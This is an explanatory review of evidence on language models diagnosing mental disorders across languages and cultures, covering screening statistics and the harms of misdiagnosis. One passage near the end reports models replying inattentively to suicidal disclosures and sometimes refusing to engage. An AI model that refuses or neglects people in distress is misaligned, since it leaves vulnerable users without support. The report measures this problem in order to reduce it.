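In *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets* (2026), Xu and Abdullah changed the nationality and language of 12 simulated patients with different levels of depression. GPT-4o-mini interviewed each one. Five models then read the conversations in pairs and decided which patient was more depressed. The table shows how often the models were right, leaving out pairs they called a tie.

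| Model | English | Mandarin | Hindi | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 95% | 86% | 88% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94% | 85% | 83% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 89% | 80% | 73% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 98% | 85% | 67% | 63% |
| Llama3-8B | 84% | 76% | 65% | 45% |

Llama3-8B was useless in Bengali, since tossing a coin would score 50%. The two large models did well with the same conversations, so the small models' failures weren't simply due to bad Bengali in the test. The small models' mistakes were also more serious. In Bengali, 77% of DeepSeek-R1-8B's errors involved patients in different severity categories.

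But the study took English-speaking patients and changed their nationality and language. It did nothing to make them describe distress as a Bangladeshi villager would, so the large models' high scores don't show that these models would understand manoshik chap.

*Large Language Models for Mental Health* (Raihan, Puspo and colleagues, 2026) found that large models also did well on real Bengali posts from the social network X. The study uses the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses depressed posts or wrongly flags others. With step-by-step instructions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.91 and the small model Ministral 8B scored 0.43. People who post about depression probably describe it in more recognisable terms than many clinic patients would.

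The results in *Lost without translation* look much worse. Shivaprakash and colleagues tested whether software could sort 247 phrases in 11 languages into depression, two kinds of mania and ordinary mood. A model built for Indian languages sorted 31% of the untranslated phrases correctly, about what it would have scored by calling everything depression. A different model sorted 80% correctly after Gemini 2.5 Pro translated the phrases into English, and 81% with translations by bilingual psychiatrists.

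Shivaprakash and colleagues go too far in concluding that current models can't meaningfully represent mood states expressed in Indian languages. They tested embeddings, the numerical representations of meaning that software uses to group similar texts, rather than a chatbot's answers. Gemini's translations worked almost as well as the psychiatrists', so it must have interpreted most of the phrases correctly. Some of the test material was also faulty. The software that converted phrases into Indian scripts turned the Hindi word "aise" ("like this") into the names of the letters A, I, S and E. Some phrases also fit more than one mood. "Thik nahi hai" ("it hasn't been good") is listed under both depression and dysphoric mania, so even a perfect model couldn't have sorted every phrase correctly.

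There is even less evidence for African languages. The pilot of Nigeria's GENSCORE project is the closest to clinical screening, and it covers only Nigerian Pidgin. *Benchmarking Sociolinguistic Diversity in Swahili NLP* (2025) includes a Swahili dataset with anxiety scores, but the sample answers express reasonable worries about the cost of treatment and what a doctor might find, which don't amount to an anxiety disorder.

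None of these studies tested whether models can diagnose psychosis. The nearest evidence comes from languages with much more text online. *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk* (2025) reports that a model scored interviews with people at risk of schizophrenia about as well in other languages, mostly Spanish and Korean, as in English. Its total scores correlated moderately with clinicians' ratings (0.54, where 1 would be perfect). Models therefore don't always do worse outside English, but success in Spanish may not carry over to Hausa.

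### When distress is described as pain

Even an accurate word-for-word translation can mislead by losing the meaning of an idiom. *Impact of the increased asylum seeker population*, a study of a British crisis service, gives the English examples "a weight on my shoulders" and "a pain in the neck".

The Korean term "hwabyung" refers to an illness that follows long-suppressed anger at an injustice. People with it often feel tightness in the chest or heat rising through the body. Kim and colleagues point out that Western diagnostic systems have no direct equivalent. If a patient mentions only the tightness and the heat, a model might suggest heart disease, and the injustice might never come up. A model could miss the diagnosis of the woman with headaches at the health centre in the same way.

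A model can also mistake a physical illness for depression. In Nigerian Pidgin, "my head dey heavy" can express tiredness or low mood. A model that has learned to treat the phrase as a symptom of depression might overlook malaria in someone with a headache. The safest response is to ask about both physical and psychological symptoms, including fever, sleep, worries and loss of interest.

Sometimes a patient's term has no matching psychiatric category. *Policy and practice implications of contextual understanding* describes a study of local terms for distress in four districts of Sierra Leone. The only consistent syndrome the researchers found was "crase", which covers psychotic behaviour and many other signs of distress. People had no agreed terms for milder disorders and used overlapping ones. A model that translates "crase" as "psychosis" would add a distinction the speaker didn't make.

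### Ordinary belief or delusion?

Clinicians have to consider whether a fixed false belief is normal in the person's community before calling it a delusion. A man who says that a jealous relative has sent a spirit to make him ill may be repeating what his whole village believes. A model that learned about delusions mainly from Western cases might record his statement as a symptom of psychosis. He could then be referred to a distant hospital or given an antipsychotic he doesn't need.

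But religious or traditional content doesn't make a belief healthy. Suppose his family also believes in spirits but finds his version bizarre. He has stopped eating with them, hardly sleeps and says the spirit controls his thoughts. These changes and his family's reaction would be much better evidence of psychosis than the mention of a spirit.

People within a group can sometimes tell which beliefs are abnormal for that group when clinicians can't. *I was trying to save the world*, a study of Western Buddhist meditators, describes cases in which a meditation teacher recognised a student's ideas as abnormal even by the group's standards. In a village clinic, a relative or religious leader might be able to make the same judgement, if the patient agrees to involve them and the relative isn't contributing to the problem.

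*The humanitarian AI paradox* argues that AI trained on Western categories may misread spiritual explanations and bodily complaints, and mistake normal reactions to a crisis for illness. This argument is plausible, but it isn't based on a measured error rate. The paper also claims that AI lacks the relationship with a patient that lets a clinician probe and adapt. Models can ask follow-up questions, as PsyCIDRA did, but they usually don't know the patient's family or the beliefs of the community.

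### The Cultural Formulation Interview

Psychiatrists already have a method for these cases, the Cultural Formulation Interview in DSM-5. It consists of 16 open questions about how patients understand their problem, what they think caused it, what makes it better or worse, how they have coped and what help they want. It also has a version for relatives.

*A Hispanic Female Presenting With the Cultural Syndrome "El Salto"*, a case report about anxiety that took a bodily form, recommends the interview. It also suggests asking patients how they would describe the feeling to a friend or relative, and whether they know others in the community who have had something similar.

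The woman with manoshik chap might answer such questions by saying that a moneylender comes every Friday and that she sleeps well once he has been paid. Or she might say that the loan was settled months ago, but she no longer enjoys her children and wishes she were dead. She would then need urgent help, even though she had used the same phrase for her distress. The interview gives the nurse a much better idea of what to check, but it doesn't replace the criteria for depression.

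Direct evidence that language models can conduct this interview seems to be lacking. Noticing which answer needs a follow-up, and reporting that answer without turning it into a diagnosis, is harder than reading out the 16 questions. Researchers could test this by having a model and a local clinician each interview the same patients, then asking the patients which summary better described their problem.

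### The same symptoms in a different patient

A model's diagnosis might also depend on the patient's personal characteristics. Researchers can test for this by giving a model the same case twice and changing one detail, such as the patient's sex. *Exploring Biases of Large Language Models in the Field of Mental Health* does this for gender and sexual orientation in cases of anorexia and bulimia. No one seems to have run comparable tests for ethnicity, caste or poverty in African and South Asian clinics.

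Indirect evidence gives some reason for concern. Xu and Abdullah cite research in which models told to play people of different nationalities attributed certain emotions disproportionately to certain countries. Kim and colleagues cite studies suggesting that models over-represent Western patients and can ignore demographic differences that matter clinically. Neither finding shows how often a psychiatric diagnosis would change. GPT-4's lower accuracy with young Chinese inpatients doesn't establish bias either, because their illnesses and records also differed.

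In the Rwandan study, doctors rated every answer for possible demographic bias, but some bias is visible only when someone compares answers. For example, a model might suggest depression for a wealthy woman and "family stress" for a poor woman with identical symptoms, and each answer could look fair on its own.

A changed diagnosis isn't always unfair, though. Sudden confusion is more likely to suggest dementia or delirium at 75 than at 25, and psychosis in a woman who gave birth last week needs urgent treatment for reasons that don't apply to a man with the same symptoms. Clinicians would need to decide in advance which details should matter.

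### Which remedies help?

**Translating into English** is the cheapest remedy, and the Korean study suggests that it can greatly improve a small model. Raihan and colleagues translated posts into English and then back into the original language, and models usually did worse on the translated versions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the Bengali posts, for example, fell from 0.91 to 0.85. This does not contradict the Korean study, because the posts contained errors from two translations and the models were still not working in English.

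Translation makes most sense when a model is weak in the patient's language. In Rwanda, stronger models performed only slightly worse in Kinyarwanda, so translating might not be worth the extra cost and delay. Whenever the software translates, it should show the nurse the patient's original words beside the translation. A nurse who speaks Bengali could then notice if "manoshik chap" had been mistranslated as "depression".

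**Local training data** can teach a model expressions it has rarely seen. In the GENSCORE pilot, reported in *Finetuning Large Language Models for Automated Depression Screening in Nigerian Pidgin English* (2026), Olufadewa, Adesina and colleagues collected 432 spoken answers from young Nigerian adults. Psychologists, linguists and Pidgin speakers explained the idioms and scored each answer from 0 to 3, as in the PHQ-9. After further training on most of these answers, GPT-4.1 matched the human scores 94.5% of the time, and two small models matched them 82.7% and 71.8% of the time.

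These figures are much less certain than they look. The test set contained only 42 answers, and no whole number out of 42 gives 94.5%. The pilot doesn't report how the models performed before the extra training, so it can't show how much the local data helped. It also measured agreement on single answers, not whether a person had depression.

Local experts can supply knowledge that text from elsewhere would not contain. Hasan and colleagues held a workshop in Bangladesh with para-counsellors, psychologists, psychiatrists and people who had experienced mental illness. Starting from 69 counselling cases, they mapped how problems, effects and remedies are connected. One chain runs from economic hardship to lost sleep to a belief in spiritual affliction, a connection that the label "anxiety" would hide.

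Four models each drafted counselling advice with this map and with ordinary search through the same cases. The average rating improved from 2.6 with ordinary search to about 2.0 with the map, on a scale where 1 is best and 5 is worst. Gemma 3 27B, the weakest of the four, did almost as well with the map as the best models did without it. But the drafts remained weakest on family and economic circumstances, which manoshik chap is often about. The study also didn't test whether the map improves diagnosis.

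**Local validation** means testing the finished tool on local patients against a sound reference standard. The other remedies may improve a model, but they can't establish how often it is right. For manoshik chap, the standard should be a separate interview by a Bengali-speaking clinician, and the people tested should include some who are under pressure but not ill. The test should use the clinic's noisy recordings, and researchers should report results separately for each language, because good results in Hindi and Bengali could hide poor ones in Khasi if they were averaged together.

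Simpler tools, such as questionnaires a nurse could use without AI, should also be adapted to the local language and culture. *Rethinking pathways to well-being* describes how researchers studying displaced Muslim women added two Iraqi idioms, "tired soul" and "heart squeezed", to a standard distress questionnaire. "Tired soul" resembles moderate to severe depression, and "heart squeezed" resembles anxiety.

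## How many of the people a model flags would be ill?

Any screening tool will flag some people who aren't ill, even one tested in the right language on local patients. A nurse looking at a flagged patient needs to know how likely the patient is to have the disorder. This probability is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the disorder. It depends on the tool's sensitivity and specificity, but also on prevalence, which is how common the disorder is among the people screened.

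### From accuracy to counts of people

Some of the flagged people are ill, and their share of everyone tested is sensitivity × prevalence. The rest are false alarms, and their share is (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence). Dividing the ill people by the total gives the formula:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

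Suppose 1,000 patients come to a clinic, 10% of them have depression, and a tool has 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity. That sensitivity and specificity are realistic. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* cites a large pooled analysis in which the PHQ-9 had both with a cut-off of 10.

The tool flags 85 of the 100 people with depression and misses 15. It also flags 135 (15%) of the 900 people without depression. So 85 (39%) of the 220 people it flags have depression. The table compares this result with that of an equally accurate tool in a survey of 10,000 people, 1% of whom have psychosis.

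| | Depression, 1,000 clinic patients | Psychosis, 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disorder | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged correctly | 85 | 85 |
| Missed | 15 | 15 |
| Flagged wrongly | 135 | 1,485 |
| All flagged | 220 | 1,570 |
| Positive predictive value | 39% | 5% |

Somebody would have to assess seven times as many flagged people to find one person with psychosis as to find one with depression. Specificity would need to be above 99% for even half of the people flagged for psychosis to have it. It would be much easier to use the tool only on people whose relatives or neighbours are already worried. If one in five of them had psychosis, the same tool would be right about 59% of those it flagged.

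Prevalence also differs between places. *Validity and diagnostic accuracy of the Luganda version* cites two surveys of adults in rural Uganda that put major depression at 17% and 24%. If prevalence were 24%, the depression tool's positive predictive value would be 64% instead of 39%.

A single accuracy figure can hide all of this, as it did with MAGI. In *When Symptoms Are Not Enough*, GPT-4.1 Mini correctly identified whether a person had depression for 86% of 555 people, but a model that never flagged anyone would have been right for 85%.

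### Adding a second assessment

Suppose a nurse assesses the 220 people flagged for depression, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The nurse confirms about 77 of the 85 who are ill and wrongly confirms about 14 of the 135 who aren't. About 90 people remain flagged, and 85% of them have depression. But the nurse also misses eight or nine people who are ill, in addition to the 15 the model missed.

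This calculation assumes that the two assessments err independently, so that the nurse is no more likely to misclassify a patient whom the tool misclassified than any other patient. That is often untrue. *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters* (Kendall, Denkinger and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of people who have recovered from tuberculosis. They may have an abnormal chest X-ray and leftover bacterial DNA in their sputum, so two different tests can both be wrong about the same person. Recent grief could similarly cause two assessments of depression to be wrong.

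At the other extreme, the errors might overlap as much as possible. A second assessment with 90% specificity would wrongly flag 90 of the 1,000 patients. If all 90 were among the 135 whom the tool had already wrongly flagged, those 90 would stay flagged. The second assessment would also confirm all 85 correctly flagged patients, leaving 175 people flagged, of whom only 49% have depression. It would be far less useful as a check than before, even though its accuracy is the same.

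Two assessments of one transcript will probably be closer to this extreme, because anything the interview left out or the patient misremembered affects both. Running the same model twice is worse, since it will tend to misread the same sentence in the same way. Using a different model may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

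Evidence from depression supports the same conclusion. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* combined 11 open models with different instructions and scoring methods to make 880 "raters". Each rater scored the same 189 interviews, and these ratings were compared with the participants' own scores on the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without its question about suicide. When the more accurate raters each had to flag the same number of people, they disagreed with the PHQ-8 on 24% of participants. If those errors had been independent, two raters would have disagreed on roughly a third of participants, but they disagreed on 18%, so they must have shared many of their mistakes.

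A nurse who talks to the patient and a relative without first reading the model's conclusion is a much better second assessor. The nurse may still make some of the same mistakes as the model, so the only way to know how well the two work together is to test both steps on the same patients.

### Moving the threshold

Most screening tools produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a patient is flagged. A lower threshold misses fewer ill people but raises more false alarms. *Detection of depression in low resource settings* (Kohrt, Luitel and colleagues, 2016) shows this trade-off. Researchers read a Nepali version of the PHQ-9 to 125 patients in rural primary care. Counsellors who didn't know the scores then gave each patient a structured interview and found that 17 had depression.

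| PHQ-9 cut-off | Flagged | Flagged correctly | False alarms | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 66 | 17 | 49 | 0 |
| 10 | 38 | 16 | 22 | 1 |
| 12 | 29 | 15 | 14 | 2 |
| 15 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 7 |

Raising the cut-off from 7 to 10 avoids 27 false alarms and misses one more person, which many clinics would accept. Raising it from 12 to 15 avoids only nine false alarms and misses five more people. The exact numbers are uncertain because there were only 17 depressed patients, but the pattern is typical. The choice of cut-off depends on how much harm a missed case does compared with a false alarm.

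A language model's threshold can change without anyone intending it. Researchers often report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen ill person scores higher than a randomly chosen well person. The AUC measures how well a tool ranks people but not how many it will flag. Two of the 11 open models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, had almost the same AUC in typical set-ups (0.81 and 0.80). Among 100 people of whom 30 were above the PHQ-8 cut-off, Qwen would flag 24 and miss 14 of the 30, while Mistral would flag 80 and miss one. Even reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", typically changed the share of people flagged by 21 percentage points.

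A clinic can correct much of this by resetting the threshold on local patients. In the same study, doing so with 40 people whose PHQ-8 scores were known raised accuracy from 61% to 75% and halved the disagreement between raters. But about 30% of those participants were above the cut-off. In a clinic where 10% of patients have depression, a sample of 40 would include about four people with depression, too few to set a threshold reliably.

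Small samples are already a problem for questionnaires. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* examined 100 studies, half of which had 28 or fewer people with major depression. The best cut-off ranged from 3 to 18. Much of that variation is probably due to chance, though some may reflect real differences between populations. A district would be safer choosing its cut-off using a few hundred patients than using 40.

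### A district with one psychiatrist

Suppose a district's health centres screen 1,000 patients a month, and its only psychiatrist can see 60 new patients a month. If nurses refer all 220 people the model flags for depression, the waiting list will grow by 160 a month. If the psychiatrist sees people in order of arrival, about 23 of the 60 seen each month will have depression and 37 will not.

A stricter threshold could reduce the number flagged to 60. If the scores of ill and well people form two bell curves of equal width, about 46 of those 60 would have depression. The psychiatrist would see twice as many ill people in the same number of appointments, but the tool would miss 54 ill people instead of 15.

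Using two thresholds therefore makes more sense. The nurse could assess everyone who scores above a low threshold, and referral to the psychiatrist could depend on the nurse's findings or on a much higher score. Most people with depression don't need a psychiatrist if the health centre can treat them.

The district should count its available appointments and nurses' hours before choosing either threshold. If patients with psychosis, mania and other urgent problems already take 40 of the 60 appointments, only 20 remain for depression, enough for 2% of the people screened. Assessing 220 people at 20 minutes each would take nurses 73 hours a month. If they can spare only 40 hours, they can assess 120 people, and a threshold that flags more than that will create a queue at the health centre instead of the hospital.

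Someone who is suicidal needs help that day, whatever their score and however full the clinic is. The depression score alone also shouldn't decide who sees a specialist, because a patient with a moderate score and a history of mania may need one more than a patient with a high score.

When referral places are scarce, the choice of model also affects who gets them. If each rater in the 880-rater study selected only the highest-scoring tenth of participants, two of the more accurate raters would typically disagree on 46% of their selections. A district that switched models could therefore give almost half of its referral places to different people without changing the number of referrals.

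### Clear hospital cases and mild distress

These calculations assume that the tool is as accurate in the clinic as it was in the study, but often it won't be. Tests make most of their mistakes on people close to the boundary between ill and well. Hospital patients are usually well past that boundary, but many people who visit a health centre are close to it, such as a farmer who has slept badly since the harvest failed. A study of clear cases therefore tends to make a tool look better than it would be in primary care, a problem known as spectrum bias.

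*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) illustrates this with an invented test for bacterial infection. In a study comparing infected patients from a hospital ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, the test has 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity. In a second study, of the general population, the figures are 72% and 92%. A family doctor whose patients have a 10% chance of infection would expect 78% of positive results to be correct based on the first study, but only 50% based on the second. Adjusting the first study's result for lower prevalence isn't enough, because sensitivity and specificity also differ between the two studies.

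Sensitivity usually falls when a tool moves from hospital to primary care, because the illness is milder there. Specificity can rise or fall. If the original study compared depressed patients with healthy volunteers, specificity will probably fall in a clinic full of people who are bereaved, anaemic or in pain. If it compared them with psychiatric patients who had other disorders, specificity might rise. The large Chinese study of hospital records can't show which would happen with GPT-4, because everyone in it had a disorder.

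Mixed distress seems to confuse language models. Among people below the PHQ-8 cut-off, the more accurate raters were more likely to flag those with more post-traumatic stress symptoms, even after allowing for their depression scores. If mild and mixed cases reduced the hypothetical tool's sensitivity to 70% and its specificity to 80%, it would flag 250 of the 1,000 clinic patients, and only 70 of them (28%) would have depression.

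### What a free questionnaire already achieves

The PHQ-9 is free to use, and researchers have tested it in many of the places where a model might help. Niyibizi, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic test accuracy*, combined 27 tests of it from 12 countries in sub-Saharan Africa. Its sensitivity was 79% and its specificity 82% overall, but 72% and 80% in clinics. At the clinic figures, if 100 of 1,000 patients had depression, the PHQ-9 would flag 252 people, 72 of them correctly, and miss the other 28 who were depressed. The PHQ-9 would therefore make many errors, but Fekadu and colleagues found that clinicians in poorer countries detect only about 7% of cases unaided.

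The PHQ-9 needs local testing, just as a model does, because results from individual studies can differ widely from the averages. With a cut-off of 10, sensitivity was 94% in the Nepali study but only 49% in a South African study of 1,885 people. Lowering the South African cut-off to 5 raised sensitivity to 84% but also increased false alarms from 144 to 480. Niyibizi and colleagues also rated 60% of the studies in their review, which covered many other questionnaires too, as having a high risk of bias in at least one respect.

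Kohrt and colleagues note that in rich countries, too, about four to six in every ten people flagged by short depression questionnaires don't have depression. These false alarms are one reason British guidelines, unlike American ones, don't recommend screening all adults.

The PHQ-9 also takes up staff time where patients can't read. In Nepal, Kohrt and colleagues reduced this burden without any AI by first asking patients whether they had "heart-mind problems", a common Nepali idiom for emotional distress that carries little stigma, and whether these interfered with daily life. Only the 59 of the 125 patients who answered yes to both questions needed the PHQ-9. This found 15 of the 17 people with depression, compared with 16 when everyone took the PHQ-9, and reduced false alarms from 22 to 18.

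A model has to improve on this kind of screening to justify its cost. One that only predicts a PHQ-9 score can't be a better guide to depression than the score itself, which the patient could supply in a few minutes. So far, models don't predict such scores very well. The average of the ratings from 330 of the 880 raters still explained only about half of the variation in participants' PHQ-8 scores.

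A model might save time by asking the questions aloud in the patient's language, or by detecting signs of depression in an ordinary consultation. With the second approach, nobody would have to administer a questionnaire. But *Depression Detection at the Point of Care* (2026) points out that this is harder than analysing an interview about symptoms, because depression is rarely the reason for the visit and the conversation covers many other things.

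A model would probably be most useful for identifying the questionnaire's false alarms. Of the 252 people whom the PHQ-9 would flag, 180 don't have depression. Suppose a model asked all 252 about grief, alcohol, medicines and physical illness, then ruled out depression in half of the 180 and, wrongly, in four of the 72 who have it. The nurse would then have 158 people to assess instead of 252, and 43% of them would have depression instead of 29%.

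## What harm can a wrong or missed diagnosis do?

False alarms can do very different amounts of harm, even though each counts as one error. If a nurse wrongly suspects depression and asks the patient to come back in a week, the patient loses a morning, but a patient whose meningitis is mistaken for psychosis may die.

Nearly all the evidence on these harms comes from clinicians' mistakes, because hardly any studies have followed patients whom a language model misdiagnosed. A wrong drug should do much the same harm whether a clinician or a model suggested it, but nobody has a good estimate of how often models would cause such errors in a clinic.

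### Bipolar disorder treated as depression

The best-known danger is that an antidepressant taken alone will trigger mania in a person with bipolar disorder, though the evidence for this is more mixed than the standard warnings suggest.

Viktorin and colleagues (2014), in *The Risk of Switch to Mania in Patients With Bipolar Disorder*, used Swedish health registers to find 3,240 people with bipolar disorder who had started an antidepressant after at least a year without one. Of these, 1,117 were not taking a mood stabiliser, a drug such as lithium that helps to prevent both mania and depression. This group had 17 diagnoses of mania in the first three months on the antidepressant, compared with seven in a similar period beforehand. The risk nearly tripled, although with such small numbers the true figure could be anywhere from 1.12 to about 7 times the earlier risk. The risk didn't rise among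 people who also took a mood stabiliser.

In *A Nationwide Target Trial Emulation Assessing the Risk of Antidepressant-Induced Mania*, Rohde and colleagues (2024) found no clear increase in mania with antidepressants among 979 people in Denmark with bipolar depression who had recently left a psychiatric ward. They call the risk negligible. But for people not taking a mood stabiliser, the plausible range ran from a 35% decrease in the risk of mania to a doubling, so the study can't rule out a substantial risk.

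A review by Peper-Nascimento, Possamai-Della and colleagues (2026), *Neurobiology of Treatment-Emergent Mania Associated with Antidepressant*, lists further studies on both sides. In the largest recent one, of 7,946 people with bipolar I disorder, those taking an antidepressant alone had the highest risk of a hospital stay for mania or a mixed episode (mania and depression together). In another study, mania was most frequent about three months before people started an antidepressant, so comparing the periods before and after they started can hide some of the drug's harm.

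In all these studies, doctors already knew that the patients had bipolar disorder. The situation in a health centre is closer to that in Patel and colleagues' *Do antidepressants increase the risk of mania and bipolar disorder* (2015), which covered 21,012 British adults diagnosed with depression. About 11 in every 1,000 developed mania or received a bipolar diagnosis each year. The rate was 11% to 47% higher with antidepressants, depending on the type, but people who got the drugs may already have been more ill.

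Suppose a clinic starts 1,000 people on antidepressants for depression, and 100 of them actually have bipolar disorder. Based on the Swedish figures, roughly one of those 100 would have an extra diagnosis of mania in the first three months. The registers counted only mania that reached psychiatric services, so milder episodes would add to this.

Going without the right treatment probably does more harm than the antidepressant. *Lithium prescription patterns for bipolar disorder at a psychiatric hospital in KwaZulu-Natal* (Motebele, Ntlantsana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 15 trials in which 61% of people on placebo relapsed within about two years, compared with 39% of those on mood-stabilising drugs. If the same difference applied to the clinic's 100 patients, 22 would have an avoidable relapse.

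Both harms are worse where follow-up is scarce. A nurse who sees the patient again after two weeks, and has told a relative to watch for sleeplessness and reckless spending, can stop the antidepressant early. If the next appointment is three months away, the manic episode may be over before anyone reviews the drug. The choice of drug may matter too. Peper-Nascimento and colleagues conclude that tricyclics, an older class of antidepressant, carry a high risk of mania. Tricyclics are often the antidepressants a clinic has.

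At a Nigerian psychiatric hospital, 44% of 246 bipolar patients on antidepressants developed mania or its milder form, hypomania, within 12 weeks (Fela-Thomas, Olotu and Esan, 2018, *Risk of manic switch with antidepressants use in patients with bipolar disorder*). Of the 246 patients, 79% had taken a tricyclic. The study had no comparison group, so it is unknown how many of these episodes the drugs caused. Only four patients took an antidepressant alone, and none of them became manic.

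Even a correct diagnosis may not help if a clinic can't monitor the treatment. Lithium becomes potentially toxic above 1.2 mmol per litre of blood and can kill, according to Sheikh, Qassem and colleagues (2022), in *Advances in Therapeutic Monitoring of Lithium in the Management of Bipolar Disorder*. Patients therefore need repeated blood tests, which require skilled staff and expensive equipment. Motebele and colleagues found that only 13 of 206 bipolar outpatients at the South African hospital they studied were taking lithium. They suggest that one reason may be that poorly staffed clinics have difficulty repeating blood tests, and they also mention medicine shortages. A false diagnosis of bipolar disorder is also dangerous because it could put someone with ordinary depression on lithium that nobody monitors.

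Even a thorough interview can't reveal mania that hasn't happened yet, and 15% to 30% of people diagnosed with depression later turn out to have bipolar disorder, according to *Bipolar Disorder: an impossible diagnosis* (2009).

### Psychosis missed or wrongly diagnosed

Studies in Malawi report that people wait 42 to 71 months after a first episode of psychosis before seeking biomedical care, according to *I think there is a certain worm that disturbs the head* (2026). Nearly half of people with mental disorders in Africa go to a traditional or religious healer first. If staff at a health centre tell a young man with psychosis that he is only stressed, he may not return for years.

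Longer delays in treating psychosis are associated with poorer outcomes, as Nkire, Kinsella and colleagues (2024) note in *What is the duration of untreated psychosis worldwide?*. This doesn't prove that delay causes the poorer outcomes, since an illness that develops slowly may be both harder to notice and harder to treat. The best evidence that delay matters comes from the TIPS programme, which deliberately shortened the wait for treatment. *Services to improve outcomes in severe mental disorders* reports that the programme affected how well people functioned ten years later.

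Specialists can also fail to act on symptoms they have written down. In *Detection of psychosis by mental health care services; a naturalistic cohort study* (2008), Boonstra, Wunderink and colleagues searched the files of 6,477 new patients at two Dutch services and found psychotic symptoms in 242. Of these, 56% had a non-psychotic diagnosis or none. Some of those diagnoses were surely right, because severe depression can also make a person hear voices. But a model that checks notes could at least prompt the clinician to look again.

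The opposite error is common too. Ayano, Demelash and colleagues (2021), in *Misdiagnosis, detection rate, and associated factors of severe psychiatric disorders*, compared the charts of 309 outpatients at Ethiopia's only psychiatric hospital with structured interviews and found that the two disagreed for 39% of patients. Of 92 people with depression, 53 had a different diagnosis in their charts, and for 29 of these it was schizophrenia. The mistake is easier to understand because about 70% of the depressed patients also had psychotic symptoms, and because psychiatric assessments at the hospital took five minutes on average, according to an unpublished finding that Ayano and colleagues mention.

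A person with depression who is wrongly diagnosed with schizophrenia may take an antipsychotic for years and never get the right treatment. The paper *Childhood-onset schizophrenia* describes how wrongly diagnosed children risk weight gain and movement disorders from drugs that don't help them. Adults face similar risks, and some of the movement disorders can persist after the patient stops taking the drug. A clinic without a laboratory may also fail to notice that an antipsychotic has raised a patient's blood sugar.

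The side effects are well documented, but Ayano and colleagues didn't record how the misdiagnosed patients fared. The patients had been ill for ten years on average, so some of the wrong diagnoses may have gone uncorrected for a long time. A model that reads old notes could prolong such errors by repeating the recorded diagnosis.

### A physical illness treated as psychiatric

Bacterial meningitis can kill within a day. If the man with a fever who heard his neighbours plotting had it, and the nurse gave him an antipsychotic and sent him home, he would lose the hours in which antibiotics could save him. The drug might also calm him, which his family could mistake for recovery, and some antipsychotics make seizures more likely.

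Other mistakes cause harm slowly. A woman with an underactive thyroid might take antidepressants for a year and stay tired, when a cheap daily tablet would have treated the cause. She could still recover if somebody eventually ordered the blood test, but without a laboratory, her clinician might mistake her continuing tiredness for depression that isn't responding to treatment and raise the antidepressant dose.

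A psychiatric label can also affect how clinicians interpret later complaints. They may attribute a patient's chest pain or weight loss to the known mental illness, a mistake called diagnostic overshadowing. A model given notes that begin with "history of psychosis" could easily make the same mistake.

Leaving these illnesses untreated is clearly dangerous. There seem to be no good figures for how often this happens in rural clinics, or for whether a model would make it more or less common. A model would prevent some of these errors if it prompted a nurse to take a temperature, but it could cause more by confidently naming a psychiatric disorder.

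### Grief or hardship given a diagnosis and a drug

Diagnosing depression in someone who doesn't have it may be the most common error, since most people whom a depression tool flags in an ordinary clinic don't have depression. It is also usually the least harmful. A grieving widow who takes an antidepressant she doesn't need may feel sick or sleepy for a few weeks and recover in her own time.

A mistaken prescription is more serious where care is scarce. If the clinic runs out of the drug and the patient stops suddenly, she may have withdrawal symptoms that look like a relapse. If nobody reviews the prescription, she may stay on the drug for years. Amitriptyline, a tricyclic antidepressant common in poorer countries, is very dangerous in overdose, so a month's supply puts a means of suicide in the home of someone in distress.

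A diagnosis can also draw attention away from the cause of a person's distress. A woman who loses sleep before a moneylender's visits needs help with the debt, but a prescription may persuade her family that the cause is mental illness. This harm is plausible but very hard to measure.

Bereaved people can also have depression, and a nurse who assumes every sad widow is only grieving will miss some who are suicidal. The nurse can offer support now and reassess the patient in two weeks without prescribing anything, if the patient is able to return. Otherwise the nurse has to decide in one visit and may prescribe just in case.

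### Do models recognise suicide risk?

Misjudging a person's risk of suicide can be fatal within hours, and a diagnosis predicts that risk poorly. Many people with depression are never suicidal, and some suicidal people have no mental disorder that a questionnaire would detect.

In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models posts in which people disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including 1,504 from a Reddit support forum. A separate model, GPT-5-nano, checked each reply for 29 possible faults. When the models had no special instructions, between 18% and 64% of their replies to the Reddit posts had at least one fault, depending on the model. The main fault was inattention to what the person had disclosed.

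A reply with one fault isn't necessarily dangerous, and a model did the scoring, so the results are more useful for comparing instructions than for counting harmful replies. When the researchers told the models that a post expressed suicidal thoughts, the models engaged more, but their replies didn't reliably become safer. A protocol written with clinicians worked much better, reducing both faults and refusals. It set out how to acknowledge the disclosure, ask about immediate safety and help the person find support. Developers can evidently prevent some bad replies with little effort.

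Models find it harder to recognise risk when a patient expresses it indirectly. Goel and colleagues cite simulations from 2026 in which models sounded empathetic but assessed risk inconsistently and missed signs that were indirect or culturally embedded. For example, a farmer at risk of suicide might say that his brother will look after the children, or that he has paid what he owes and can rest now. A model might take the remark about his debts literally and congratulate him, while a nurse who knew him would ask what he meant.

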